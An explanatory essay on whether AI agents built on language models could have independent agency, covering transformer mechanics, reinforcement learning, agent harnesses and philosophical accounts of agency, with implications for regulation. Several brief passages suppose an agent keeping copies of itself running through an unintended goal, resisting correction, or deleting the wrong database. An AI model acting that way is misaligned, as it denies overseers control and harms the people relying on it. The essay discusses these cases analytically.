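# Whether generative AI systems could have independent agency, and what that would mean for regulating them

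## What are generative AI systems, and how do they become agents?

Generative AI systems are computer programs trained on large amounts of data to produce text, images, code or actions. The best known are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text from the text before it. At first people used them mainly to answer questions. Developers now also build them into AI agents, by placing them inside software that can run commands, open files and search the web. One instruction to an agent can start hours of work without further human direction.

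People disagree over whether such a system could act independently, partly because "independent" has at least three meanings. Operational independence means carrying out a task without step-by-step human direction. Goal independence means pursuing goals that no user, operator or developer set. Self-governance, which is closer to what philosophers mean by autonomy, means setting standards for oneself and correcting one's conduct by them. An ordinary coding agent has much operational independence because of how engineers build it. The dispute is about goal independence and self-governance.

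### From text to prediction

A language model calculates with numbers, so software first has to cut text into units and number them. These units, called tokens, can be common words, fragments of rarer words or punctuation marks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer." One common method keeps "beautiful" and "summer" whole and splits "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den", which makes seven tokens with the full stop. Fragments are a compromise between whole words, which would require an enormous vocabulary that still missed new words, and single letters, which would turn every text into a very long sequence.

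Each token then gets an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) that training adjusts so that tokens with similar uses have similar lists. The list for "bank" is at first the same whether the sentence is about money or a river, but it then passes through a stack of layers, each of which revises it based on the surrounding tokens.

In most current language models, these layers follow a design called the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed for machine translation. Earlier networks processed a sentence one word at a time, so information from the beginning could be lost over many steps. A transformer layer links any two positions directly and processes all positions of a training text in parallel, which made it practical to train on far more text.

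The link between positions is a calculation called attention. From each token's current vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of information would help to update this token, the key encodes what kind of information a token has to offer, and the value carries the information itself. The layer compares the current token's query with another token's key by a dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. It divides each score by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in a key. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. In symbols:

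$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

*Q*, *K* and *V* are tables of the queries, keys and values of all the tokens. The *T* swaps the rows and columns of *K* so that every query can be compared with every key.

For example, suppose *d* is 64, as in the original transformer, and the current token's query has dot products of 16 and 0 with the keys of two earlier tokens (ignoring the token's own key for simplicity). Dividing by the square root of 64, which is 8, gives scaled scores of 2 and 0. Softmax raises the constant *e* to each score and divides each result by their total. Since *e*² is about 7.39 and *e*⁰ is 1, the weights are 7.39/8.39, or about 0.88, and 1/8.39, or about 0.12. If the two tokens' values are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the output is about (0.88, 0.12), which is mostly the first token's information with a little of the second's.

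Without the division by √*d*, the raw scores of 16 and 0 would leave the second token with about one nine-millionth of the weight. When softmax is that lopsided, small changes to the model barely alter its output and training stalls. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of the query and key behave like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d*. Its typical size is therefore √*d*, which makes √*d* the natural divisor.

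Language models also block attention to later tokens by setting those scores to minus infinity, so that softmax gives them no weight. Otherwise, during training, the model's input would include the token it has to predict. Each layer runs several attention calculations in parallel (eight in the original design), and a small network then processes each token's vector separately before the next layer begins.

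After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein use the prompt "The cat sat on the", for which the model gives some probability to each of "mat", "banana" and "aardvark". Software picks a fairly probable token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A long answer requires many repetitions of this process. The model's parameters, the numbers set during training, stay the same throughout.

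### Pre-training and post-training

Those parameters, which can number more than a trillion, start out random. In pre-training, developers feed the model existing text, compare its predictions with the token that actually came next, and use a procedure called gradient descent to adjust the parameters slightly so that this token would have received a higher probability. In Goldstein and Levinstein's example, a model given the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina* as far as "in its own" should learn to raise the probability of "way". The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For "the cat sat", it is the probability of "the" at the start, times the probability of "cat" after "the", times the probability of "sat" after "the cat". A model that gets better at predicting each next token therefore also gets better at modeling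 the whole text. Even SmolLM3, a small open model that van Duijn and colleagues describe, was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens.

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training, the further training that shapes how the model behaves, often begins with examples of good answers, which the model learns to predict as it would any other text. Developers then usually turn to reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a second model trained to imitate human ratings. For mathematics and code, it can come from an automatic checker, which might give +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. In one common method, the model attempts the same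 problem several times, and training favours the attempts that did better than the rest.

Reinforcement learning typically rewards the result of a whole sequence of actions because often only the result can be scored. In pre-training, every token has a right answer, which is the one in the text. But when a model repairs a program, there is no right answer about which file to open first, and checking whether the finished program works is much easier than writing out the ideal steps. Training therefore scores the outcome and adjusts the probability of the choices that led to it. A reward at the end doesn't show which steps earned it, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. As a result, training can strengthen useless or unwelcome steps in a successful attempt along with the good ones. Arguments about whether models have goals often return to this stage because it selects for getting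 results as well as for resemblance to human writing.

### From a model to an agent

A model by itself only turns text into more text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in software called a harness, which sends the model its input and acts on its output. Van Duijn and colleagues summarize this as agentic LLM = LLM + harness. The harness is ordinary code that repeats these steps in a simple loop. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) uses a small task to illustrate the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

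1. The user types an instruction: add an architecture diagram to the README, the file that introduces a software project.
2. The harness assembles a prompt. Along with the instruction it includes general guidance, descriptions of the available tools (one runs commands on the computer, another searches the web), the rules on which folders the agent may change, and the name of the current folder.
3. The model produces output tokens. At this point they amount to a request to run a command that displays the README.
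4. The harness runs the command, adds both the request and the file's contents to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats. Later requests can edit the file or run the project's tests, and the results go into the prompt in the same way, so an error message in one round can lead to a correction in the next.
6. Eventually the model's output contains no tool request, only a message to the user that the diagram is in place. The harness treats this as the end of the turn and hands control back.

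In Bolin's example, the user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed. This reply starts a new turn, and the prompt for that turn includes the whole history.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in advance and the model only fills them in. In an agent, the model's outputs determine the sequence. This gives the agent operational independence, but the user still supplies the goal. Developers also commonly set limits, such as a maximum number of rounds or points at which the agent must stop and ask.

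The model keeps no record from one call to the next, so Codex resends the conversation every time, and this growing text is the agent's working memory. Its length is limited by the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call. A single turn can involve hundreds of tool requests, so Codex replaces the text with a shorter version when it passes a threshold. Starting a new session is even harder for long projects. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's engineers as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before."

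The usual remedy is persistent memory, which can be as simple as a folder of notes. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude models create, read, update and delete files that remain after a session closes. A coding agent might record on Monday that the tests fail without a certain setting, and a new session on Tuesday can read the file and continue the work. Much of an agent's continuity over days therefore consists of stored text that a person can in principle read or alter. However, Codex now replaces a long conversation with a stand-in that includes an encrypted item the user cannot read.

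By late 2026 agents often complete software work that would take a skilled programmer a day or longer, and developers run them alone or in large teams. Engineers at Anthropic describe an arrangement in which a planner, a generator and an evaluator built complete applications over several hours without human help. Agents also assist with shopping, medicine, financial trading and scientific research. They still make mistakes, and an early mistake in a long task can spoil everything after it.

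### What the word "agent" settles

The word "agent" means very little on its own. Chemists call a substance an agent if it can cause a reaction, and computer scientists have never agreed on a definition. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces the complaint back to the 1990s, when two prominent researchers already feared that "agent" would become a "noise term". The software developer Simon Willison thinks engineers have now settled on a usable definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". This definition fits Codex well, but it leaves out where the goal came from.

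Bent's own stricter proposal deliberately leaves the same gap. To count as an agent, a system must change its environment, pursue goals through several steps and keep track of the state of things, but the goals may come from outside or from within. A system could therefore meet every condition using only goals that somebody gave it. Bent accordingly speaks of "agenticness" and leaves "agency", which raises philosophical questions about intention and meaning, to others. But Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) complain in *Transforming Agency* that philosophers and companies often take the agency of language models for granted. The label "agent" on a product is evidence of how engineers built it, but it isn't evidence of goal independence or self-governance.

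### The vocabulary of regulation

Discussions of how to control these systems use five terms that are easily confused. Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a system meets a stated standard. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) stresses that this body should be independent and notes that it typically needs accreditation itself. Licensing is permission from a public authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. An audit is an examination of a system or an organisation against set criteria, and its findings may or may not lead to a certificate. Oversight is continuing human or official supervision of a system, with power to correct or stop it. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a precisely stated property. For a coding agent, an engineer might prove that the harness never lets a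 command write outside the permitted folder, but that would not show whether the diagram was right.

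## What would it mean for an AI system to have independent agency?

### Three kinds of independence

A coding agent that pursues only its user's goal has operational independence without goal independence, as does a driverless taxi. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) points out that the passenger chooses the destination, while the car has to plan the trip and make split-second decisions on the way. The paper's July 2026 version describes the goals of current AI agents as "mostly specified exogenously", meaning from outside.

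These systems do choose subgoals. An agent asked to fix a bug might first write a test that nobody requested, but the test serves the user's purpose. Goal independence requires more than choosing subgoals. An agent would have it if, for example, it tried to keep copies of itself running, regardless of its task, because training had left it with a tendency that no developer intended.

The tendency in this example can still count as goal independence despite its ordinary cause, because human goals have causes too. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports a warning by the philosopher Jeff Sebo against holding AI to a stricter standard than people, since biology and upbringing shape people too. Goal independence is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because an accident of training could be enough to produce it.

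Someone can also have their own goals but very little operational independence. People with locked-in syndrome can communicate only with their eyes and need help with almost everything. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* treats them as agents in every respect except their ability to affect the world directly. The AI equivalent would be a chatbot that had acquired an unintended goal but could pursue it only through the people who read its answers.

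Self-governance also differs from acquiring new preferences. Cats acquire new preferences, but presumably they never consider whether they ought to have them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that this kind of reflection separates persons from other agents. For example, a smoker can want a cigarette and also have what Frankfurt called a second-order desire, to stop wanting it. The philosopher Michael Bratman puts more weight on lasting policies about which desires should count as reasons when one decides what to do. Neither idea requires a person to invent every goal. A nurse can take all her tasks from a hospital and still refuse an order she judges to be wrong, and an AI system could in principle do the same with tasks from its user.

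### Beliefs, desires and useful predictions

All this assumes that the AI system is an agent at all. Philosophers have usually explained agency through intentional action, and the most influential theory is Donald Davidson's. In his account, you flip a switch because you want light and believe the switch will produce it, and this desire and belief cause your hand to move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* gives the example of someone who turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. The person did alert the burglar, since that was the same event as turning on the light, but didn't do it intentionally.

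The desire and belief also have to cause the movement in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and intends to loosen his grip. The intention unnerves him so much that his hand slips open. His desire caused the result he wanted, but he didn't act. There is no agreed way to exclude such cases. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) maintains that we need the notion of cause to understand what an agent is, but admits that his own request for an analysis of agency "goes unanswered".

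With AI, the first question is whether the system has beliefs and desires at all. A model may output "I want to fix this bug" simply because programmers often write such things. On a realist view, the model has the desire only if some internal state represents the fixed bug and helps cause the model's behaviour. Davidson thought that beliefs and desires require language, which ruled out dogs. He did not think language was sufficient, so a language model's fluency would not have proved to him that it has them.

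Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. Someone taking the physical stance would trace the electrical state of every part. Someone taking the design stance would read the program and assume that it runs as designed. Both were already impractical for the best machines of 1971, so an opponent does better to take the intentional stance and ask which move would be most rational, given the goal of checkmate, the rules and the information that the machine has. Anything whose behaviour people can explain and predict in this way is an intentional system. Whether it "really" has beliefs makes no difference to the prediction. The stances are compatible, so people can treat the computer as an intentional system when they play against it and still take the physical stance when they repair it.

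If anything whose behaviour can be explained by beliefs and desires counts as an agent, the category may be too broad. Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* describes a thermostat as closing its switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65 and thought that closing the switch would help. Bennett's remedy is a unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different signals, and saying that it wants food identifies what these behaviours have in common, which a purely physiological description would not. A mechanical description already covers everything the thermostat does, so saying that it wants something adds nothing.

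Dennett's test fits coding agents well. Nobody can predict what an agent will do by reading a trillion parameters, but "it will try to make the failing test pass" is often a good guess. That guess works equally well whether the goal came from the user, the developer or an accident of training, so a successful prediction from the intentional stance is evidence that the agent has a goal but doesn't show whose goal it is.

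### Learning for the sake of later results

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) bases agency on how a system came to behave as it does. In Butlin's view, an entity is an agent if it learned to produce some of its outputs selectively in response to its inputs, and if this learning process was sensitive to instrumental value. This means that information about how outputs change later inputs influenced the process, and that the process served to increase some form of feedback over a whole episode.

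Butlin illustrates the difference with two systems. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, was trained by supervised learning, which meant the training procedure gave it the correct label after each guess. Its guesses didn't affect which picture came next, so it couldn't learn to give one answer now for the sake of something later. The other system learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning. It received only the screen and the change in score, and its moves affected what appeared on the screen next.

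The Atari system used a method called Q-learning. It keeps an estimate, *Q(s, a)*, of the total future reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action it adjusts this estimate in the direction of an error:

$$R+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

Here *R* is the reward just received, *Q(s′, a′)* is the estimate for the best action in the new state, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a system playing a game can take either a coin, which earns 1 point and ends the game, or a key, which earns nothing but opens a door worth 10 points. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update corrects the whole error. The first time the system opens the door, the error is 10 + 0 − 0, so the estimate for opening the door becomes 10. The next time it takes the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, so the estimate for the key becomes 9. The estimate for the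 coin is 1, so the system now takes the key, which earns no points itself but lets it open the door.

Like AlexNet, a base language model fails Butlin's test, because its guesses in pre-training have no effect on the text that comes next. Reinforcement learning in post-training can change this. Butlin doesn't discuss coding agents, but many of them meet both conditions, because they train on long tasks in which each command changes what the model reads next and a final check supplies the score. A chatbot trained on ratings of whole replies arguably meets them too, since each token becomes part of the input for the next one and the rating covers the full sequence.

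Imitators are an awkward case for Butlin's view of agency. Engineers can record what a reinforcement learner does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second system to copy it. The two would behave identically, but Butlin counts only the original as an agent, because only its training was sensitive to consequences. This distinction is defensible as an account of where goals come from, but much less attractive as a guide to what needs controlling, since the copy would do the same damage.

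Butlin's criterion doesn't establish goal independence either. The designers chose the Atari score as the system's goal. The system worked out only subgoals for itself, by learning which moves were worth making to raise that score.

### Agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi's standard for agency is much lower. He calls language models "intelligence-free" agents because he thinks they can act successfully without understanding anything. He and J. W. Sanders had earlier defined an agent, roughly, as a system that starts a change in its environment or exerts power on it. They accepted that this definition doesn't distinguish a man from an earthquake.

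In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier rejects the definition because it counts an earthquake as an agent. If "agent" covers everything that makes something happen, it means no more than "cause", and any interesting distinction has to come from an added adjective such as "rational" or "moral". This seems right, and a regulator who adopted the definition would first have to exclude natural events such as storms.

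Van Lier also objected, writing about chatbots in 2023, that a language model produces meaningful text only together with a user who writes the prompt, checks the answer and corrects it, so human intelligence is still part of the act. This objection is weaker now because coding agents do much of the checking and correcting themselves.

She suggests that something must be "up to" an agent. She considers self-driving laboratories, in which an AI system generates hypotheses, designs experiments and has a robotic platform carry them out. Researchers call these laboratories autonomous, but the range of possible experiments and often the method for designing them are fixed in advance, so one could also call them very advanced automation. The laboratories plainly have operational independence, but there is disagreement over whether that is enough for independent agency.

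### Agency in degrees

Chai and Railton, like Dung, describe each system's agency with a profile rather than a single yes or no. Chai and Railton list seven capacities: representing the environment, pursuing goals, attaching expected values to possible behaviours, choosing among those behaviours, planning and self-monitoring, learning when results differ from expectations, and doing all this more or less without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of this, while a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and checks the dust level has a modest amount.

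Dung uses five dimensions, and most of them have a minimal and a high level.

- Goal-directedness: at a minimum, the system seeks out certain states and maintains them despite disturbances, as bacteria do when they avoid harmful substances. At a high level, it works out which action is best from separate estimates of how good each outcome would be and which actions lead to it.
- Autonomy: at a minimum, the system starts acting without a prompt. At a high level, it relies on learning and can develop goals that its designer didn't give it.
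- Direct impact, which Dung calls efficacy: this is absent if a person has to carry out what the system proposes, low if the system acts while a person supervises, and high if it acts on the physical world without help.
- Long-term planning: the system has learned that some results are useful for reaching others, and the further ahead it can plan, the higher it scores.
- Acting for reasons, which Dung calls intentionality: the system has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them.

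The last dimension, acting for reasons, is the most disputed. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that a reinforcement learner may act for reasons if it uses a model of its environment to search ahead. Dung replies that searching ahead shows only a high level of goal-directedness, and that acting for reasons probably also requires the ability to consider a reason as a reason. Dung's stricter requirement is close to self-governance.

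"Autonomy" also means different things in the two schemes. For Chai and Railton, it is roughly operational independence. Dung's high level of autonomy includes new goals, so it also involves some goal independence. Chai and Railton also see a degree of autonomy in AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. AlphaZero was therefore independent of human examples, but its designers still decided that it should try to win.

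Profiles make some comparisons impossible, and Dung thinks this is correct. One system has more agency than another, without qualification, only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Neither a cat nor a coding agent has more agency than the other, because the cat starts acting unprompted and picks up new preferences, while the coding agent can carry out a plan with hundreds of steps.

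### Five cases compared

The table below applies three of these accounts to five cases. Dennett, Butlin and Dung did not judge every case, so some entries are inferred from their criteria. The chess program is the traditional kind, which uses hand-written rules and searches through possible moves.

| | Dennett: does it help to treat it as rational? | Butlin: did it learn to act for later results? | Dung: what is its profile? |
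|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Hardly; the mechanism explains everything | No, it doesn't learn | Close to zero throughout |
| Chess program | Yes | No, it plans without having learned | Minimal goal-directedness, little else |
| Chatbot | Yes, within limits | Not as a base model; arguably after reinforcement learning | Some goal-directedness; waits for a prompt; no direct impact |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes, if it trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps | Goal-directed; plans; changes files itself; usually waits for an instruction |
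| Person | Yes | Yes | High on all five, barring conditions such as locked-in syndrome |

Dennett and Butlin disagree about whether the chess program is an agent because Dennett cares about what helps to predict its next move, while Butlin cares about how it came to choose that move. Butlin doesn't count it as an agent because its programmers supplied its knowledge of which actions lead to which outcomes. Butlin would count AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, even though an opponent would predict both programs' moves in much the same way.

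The chatbot and the coding agent are a more practical case, because they can be the same model with the same parameters. Butlin's verdict depends on the model's training, so it is then the same for both, while Dung's depends partly on the harness. A chatbot's direct impact rises as soon as it has permission to run commands. If the harness calls the model every ten minutes without waiting for a user, the system arguably gains minimal autonomy as well. A few lines of ordinary code can therefore greatly increase operational independence, but goal independence is unchanged because the system has no new goal.

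### Do degrees leave regulators without a threshold?

If agency varies by degree along five or seven dimensions, any line between agents and non-agents may look arbitrary. A rule for "AI agents" would then either be broad enough to cover chess programs or depend on someone's subjective judgment about where to draw the line.

But the law often draws lines on continuous scales. A speed limit is useful even though driving just above it is barely more dangerous than driving just below it. Dung's scheme also has some natural breaks. A system without minimal goal-directedness isn't an agent at all, but that threshold is of little use because even bacteria and chess engines meet it. The levels of direct impact are more promising, because an inspector can often check whether a person must carry out each action, only supervises, or isn't involved at all.

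A regulator doesn't need a threshold for agency as a whole. According to Facal's summary of his contribution to the 2026 symposium, the philosopher Dominic Martin recommends starting from the practical question, such as who is responsible or what needs governing. A rule against unauthorised payments can apply to any system that can spend money without approval, whatever its score for planning. Planning and new goals matter more if the worry is that a system might resist correction.

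The objection that agency comes in degrees has some force against a single legal category of "agent" that triggers every duty at once. Someone would have to decide how much planning makes up for how little direct impact, and philosophy offers no formula for that. Thresholds based on the harness are also easy to cross after approval, since an operator can add a tool in an afternoon. Goal independence is harder to inspect than permission to spend money, so a rule based on it would need a reliable way to detect goals. These are good reasons to choose thresholds carefully, but they don't show that thresholds are impossible.

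### Consciousness and responsibility

Dung deliberately leaves experience out of the five dimensions, partly because consciousness is so hard to investigate that including it would make every judgement about agency equally contestable. Dennett likewise treats the chess computer as an intentional system regardless of whether it is conscious. Chai and Railton see little reason to think that present AI agents have subjective experience, but still ascribe agency to them. Tegan Maharaj, who works on AI safety, argued at the symposium that the kinds of agency relevant to governance and safety often don't require consciousness. An agent that deletes the wrong database does the same harm whether or not it is conscious.

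Agency and consciousness could still be connected. Many philosophers think that acting for a reason involves consciously thinking of that reason. If they are right, an unconscious system could not reach the top of Dung's scale. Dung regards this as an open question. It matters mainly for self-governance, much less for goal independence, and hardly at all for operational independence.

An agent isn't necessarily morally responsible for what it does. A toddler is conscious and pursues goals with determination, but nobody holds a toddler responsible as they would an adult. Responsibility usually requires the ability to understand and respond to moral reasons. Dung calls this ability moral agency and doesn't require it for agency in general. Moral agency also differs from moral status, which a being has if its interests count for their own sake. A toddler has full moral status despite having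 little or no moral agency.

Courts hold companies legally liable although companies have no experiences, and they hold people liable for damage their dogs do. So a finding that an AI system had its own goals would not by itself make the system liable for what it did, or excuse the people who built and deployed it.

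## Does the way language models are built rule out agency?

Philosophers who deny that language models are agents argue that the models' goals and decisions can never be their own, because of how the models work or where they came from. These philosophers don't usually dispute that the models can carry out long tasks unaided. If their objection is right, language models can never have goal independence or self-governance, however capable they become.

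### Self-maintenance

Barandiaran and Almendros think an agent must meet three conditions. Their standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar, which meets all three.

- Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so separates itself from its surroundings. The bacterium's metabolism builds its parts, including the membrane around it.
- Normativity: things can go well or badly for the system by its own standards. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it because of what each does to its survival, whatever anyone else thinks.
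- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the main source of what it does. The bacterium swims to the sugar instead of drifting there. A hospital patient may get everything he needs, but the nurse is the one acting.

Their argument is then short:

1. An agent must meet all three conditions.
2. A language model doesn't sustain itself, has no standards of its own and mostly reacts to prompts.
3. Therefore a language model is not an agent.

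The second premise fits a bare model well. People keep the servers running, and a bad answer doesn't endanger the model. Its developers chose the measure of error used to train it. It isn't even clear whether the individual would be the parameters, the text passing through them, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes.

Agent loops matter most for interactional asymmetry. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They concede that memory, planning and tools make the model more of a source of its own behaviour, since its outputs help to determine what it responds to next. They therefore think language models fail this condition only partly. A coding agent that issues hundreds of commands after one instruction is even further from merely reacting.

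Memory and reinforcement learning also weaken the objection about individuality, though less. Barandiaran and Almendros write that a model isn't directly affected by its own activity. That is true of a single call, which doesn't change the model's parameters. But notes that an agent saves can change what it does later, and in reinforcement learning the model's own attempts determine how its parameters change. A model trained this way is partly a product of its past behaviour, although it still does nothing to keep itself in existence.

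Normativity is the hardest condition to meet. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that a model can often find mistakes in its output when asked, but doesn't notice them unprompted. This evidence is partly out of date, because coding agents now run tests and repair their own errors without a user pointing them out. However, the user still sets the standard, and nothing is at stake for the agent if the tests fail.

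The first premise is more doubtful. Barandiaran and Almendros admit that on the older computational view, which treats thinking as drawing inferences from representations, it is hard to deny that language models are agents. They also don't require an agent to have a metabolism. They think a self-sustaining network of habits in people can create its own norms, such as a philosopher's concern to write a good paper. This helps explain how a hunger striker can act against bodily survival. But if habits can do this in people, the lack of a metabolism doesn't settle whether machines can be agents, and Barandiaran and Almendros leave open the possibility of a "genuine digital agency".

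Their argument is strongest against self-governance in present models. It is much weaker against goal independence, because a model can have an unintended goal left over from training even if that goal doesn't help keep the model running.

### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, is mainly concerned with moral responsibility:

1. Only an agent that can make commitments can be morally responsible.
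2. Making commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard an action as one's own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems lack both of the abilities in step 2.
5. Therefore they can't be morally responsible.

"Intentionality" here means being about something. If you think there is a dog in the yard, your thought is about the dog, and you are mistaken if there isn't one. A thermometer showing 22°C seems to be about the temperature only because people read it that way. If the number is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake. Keshet calls your thought's intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived, and thinks language models have only the derived kind.

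The title refers to the way software picks each token. Suppose, simplifying a little, that a coding agent's model gives a probability of 97% to running the tests next and 3% to deleting the folder. The software then draws one at random in those proportions. Keshet is right that this draw is no more a choice than a roll of a die. But any choice would have to be in the earlier calculations that gave running the tests 97%. Developers can also remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, which would hardly make a non-agent an agent, or the reverse.

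Barandiaran and Almendros make a similar point, though they share Keshet's scepticism. Human agency also looks like a collection of dumb "probabilistic" processes when described neuron by neuron. They think agency depends on how those processes are organised.

Keshet's description of training is also incomplete. In Keshet's account, the model learns to predict human text by always continuing from the correct words rather than its own output, and sampling begins only after training. This describes pre-training but leaves out reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own sampled attempts. Butlin's criterion for agency depends on this difference. Reinforcement learning doesn't prove that the model chooses, but it means the model's outputs reflect more than the statistics of human writing.

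Keshet extends the argument to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Such a system may generate several solutions and keep the most frequent one, but Keshet denies that it recognises any of them as supported by reasons. A model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, without being committed to either view. People contradict themselves too, but they may differ from models in that someone who has taken a position usually feels bound to defend it or give it up. A model can produce text that does either, so we can't tell from its words alone whether it is committed to anything.

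Some argue that a model's intentionality is only derived because the model handles relations between symbols and has no connection to the things they stand for. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the connection can be indirect. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the model's internal states. A barometer reading can represent a storm although neither causes the other, because falling air pressure causes both. Many models now also process images. Keshet objects that these models often neglect the image and rely on patterns in text, but this fault in particular models doesn't show that images could never help.

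Keshet could accept all this and still deny that the states mean anything to the model. It is hard to say what evidence would settle the question. If Keshet were right, models could not have goals in the full sense, because a goal has to be about something. But they could still behave as if they had goals, with the same practical effects. The commitment requirement bears only on self-governance, since a toddler has goals without commitment.

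### Derived and original goals

A thermostat set to 20 degrees has a derived goal, because the goal comes from whoever turned the dial. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that the goals of AI systems are always like this:

1. People design an AI system for a purpose, and this purpose supplies its goals.
2. Any goal that the system sets for itself is a subgoal serving that purpose.
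3. Advanced agency, such as that of human adults, requires pursuing one's own goals.
4. Therefore AI systems don't have advanced agency.

Popa allows AI systems "minimal agency", which distinguishes them from hammers. Popa's main example is software that monitors a user's mental health. It might learn warning signs that nobody listed in advance, and it might overestimate the risk of self-harm when the signs are unclear. But the aim of getting people to seek help would still belong to the designers. Popa contrasts this with the goals of living things, which come from nature and nurture.

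However, Sebo's warning against a stricter standard for AI applies here, because humans also get their goals from outside, through nature and nurture. Parents even give their children many ambitions deliberately. Suppose a couple raise their daughter to take over the family bakery, and at forty she loves running it. Running the bakery is now her own goal, even though her parents chose it for her. So a goal can be someone's own even if it was intentionally given to them.

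Popa could reply that the daughter can reconsider the bakery in light of everything else she cares about. This is a good reply, but it shifts the argument from goal independence to self-governance. Whether an AI system can reflect on its goals and revise them depends on what the system can do, not on who made it.

The comparison with evolution raises another problem for Popa's first premise. Evolution favoured whatever spread genes, yet people use contraception, so selection can produce goals that differ from what it selected for. Goldstein and Levinstein compare training to natural selection because training keeps the parameters that reduce error, much as evolution keeps traits that help organisms reproduce. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while training changes parameters in a chosen direction. They use the comparison to defend the view that models represent things.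 Applied to goals, it shows how a model could acquire a tendency that its developers never wanted, and it would be odd to call that tendency a human goal.

Popa discusses a toy robot that learns to entertain a child by running around the apartment, then collides with the child and injures them. The designers are responsible because they should have built in a safety limit. That seems right, but people can be responsible for what a machine tends to do without ever having had that as a goal.

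An appeal to evolution is a weaker reply to Keshet, who doesn't claim that meaning must have no source. Toads have internal states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and such states helped the toads' ancestors catch more flies. According to teleosemantic theories, this history of selection makes the states represent those objects. Training could make a model's internal states represent things in the same way. Keshet would then need some other difference between the model and the toad, and the obvious candidate is that the toad has experiences.

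The evolutionary reply removes an obstacle, but it doesn't show that any present model has goals of its own.

### Life and bodies

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends the view that only living things can be conscious, although perhaps not all of them are. Turning this into an argument against agency takes an extra step:

1. Only living things are conscious.
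2. Language models are not alive.
3. Therefore language models are not conscious.
4. Agency requires consciousness.
5. Therefore language models are not agents.

Seth argues for the claim about consciousness and doesn't rely on step 4. He distinguishes consciousness, or what it feels like to be something, from intelligence, which he defines as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An AI system could in principle be very intelligent without feeling anything. Dennett's and Dung's accounts of agency don't rely on step 4 either, so biological naturalism doesn't undermine them.

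Functionalists reject the first step. They think that having a mind depends on how a system's inputs, internal states and outputs affect one another, not on what it is made of, so being made of silicon wouldn't rule out a mind. Keshet replies that matching inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it, but this overlooks that functionalists also require the right internal organisation.

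Computational functionalists add that the organisation that matters for consciousness is computational. Seth doubts this because brains may do things that digital computers can only approximate, such as generating continuous electromagnetic fields, timing signals exactly and letting chemicals spread freely between cells. Some biological functions, such as digestion, also depend on particular materials, and a computer simulation of digestion doesn't digest anything. The dispute is about whether consciousness is more like digestion or more like addition, since a computer that simulates addition really does add.

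Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. But Seth also has a weaker position, reported in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), that conscious digital AI is very likely ruled out if computation isn't enough for consciousness, even if biological naturalism is false. The two sides mostly agree on the facts about language models and disagree about what consciousness is, as Van Duijn and colleagues observe, so better AI agents will not settle the dispute.

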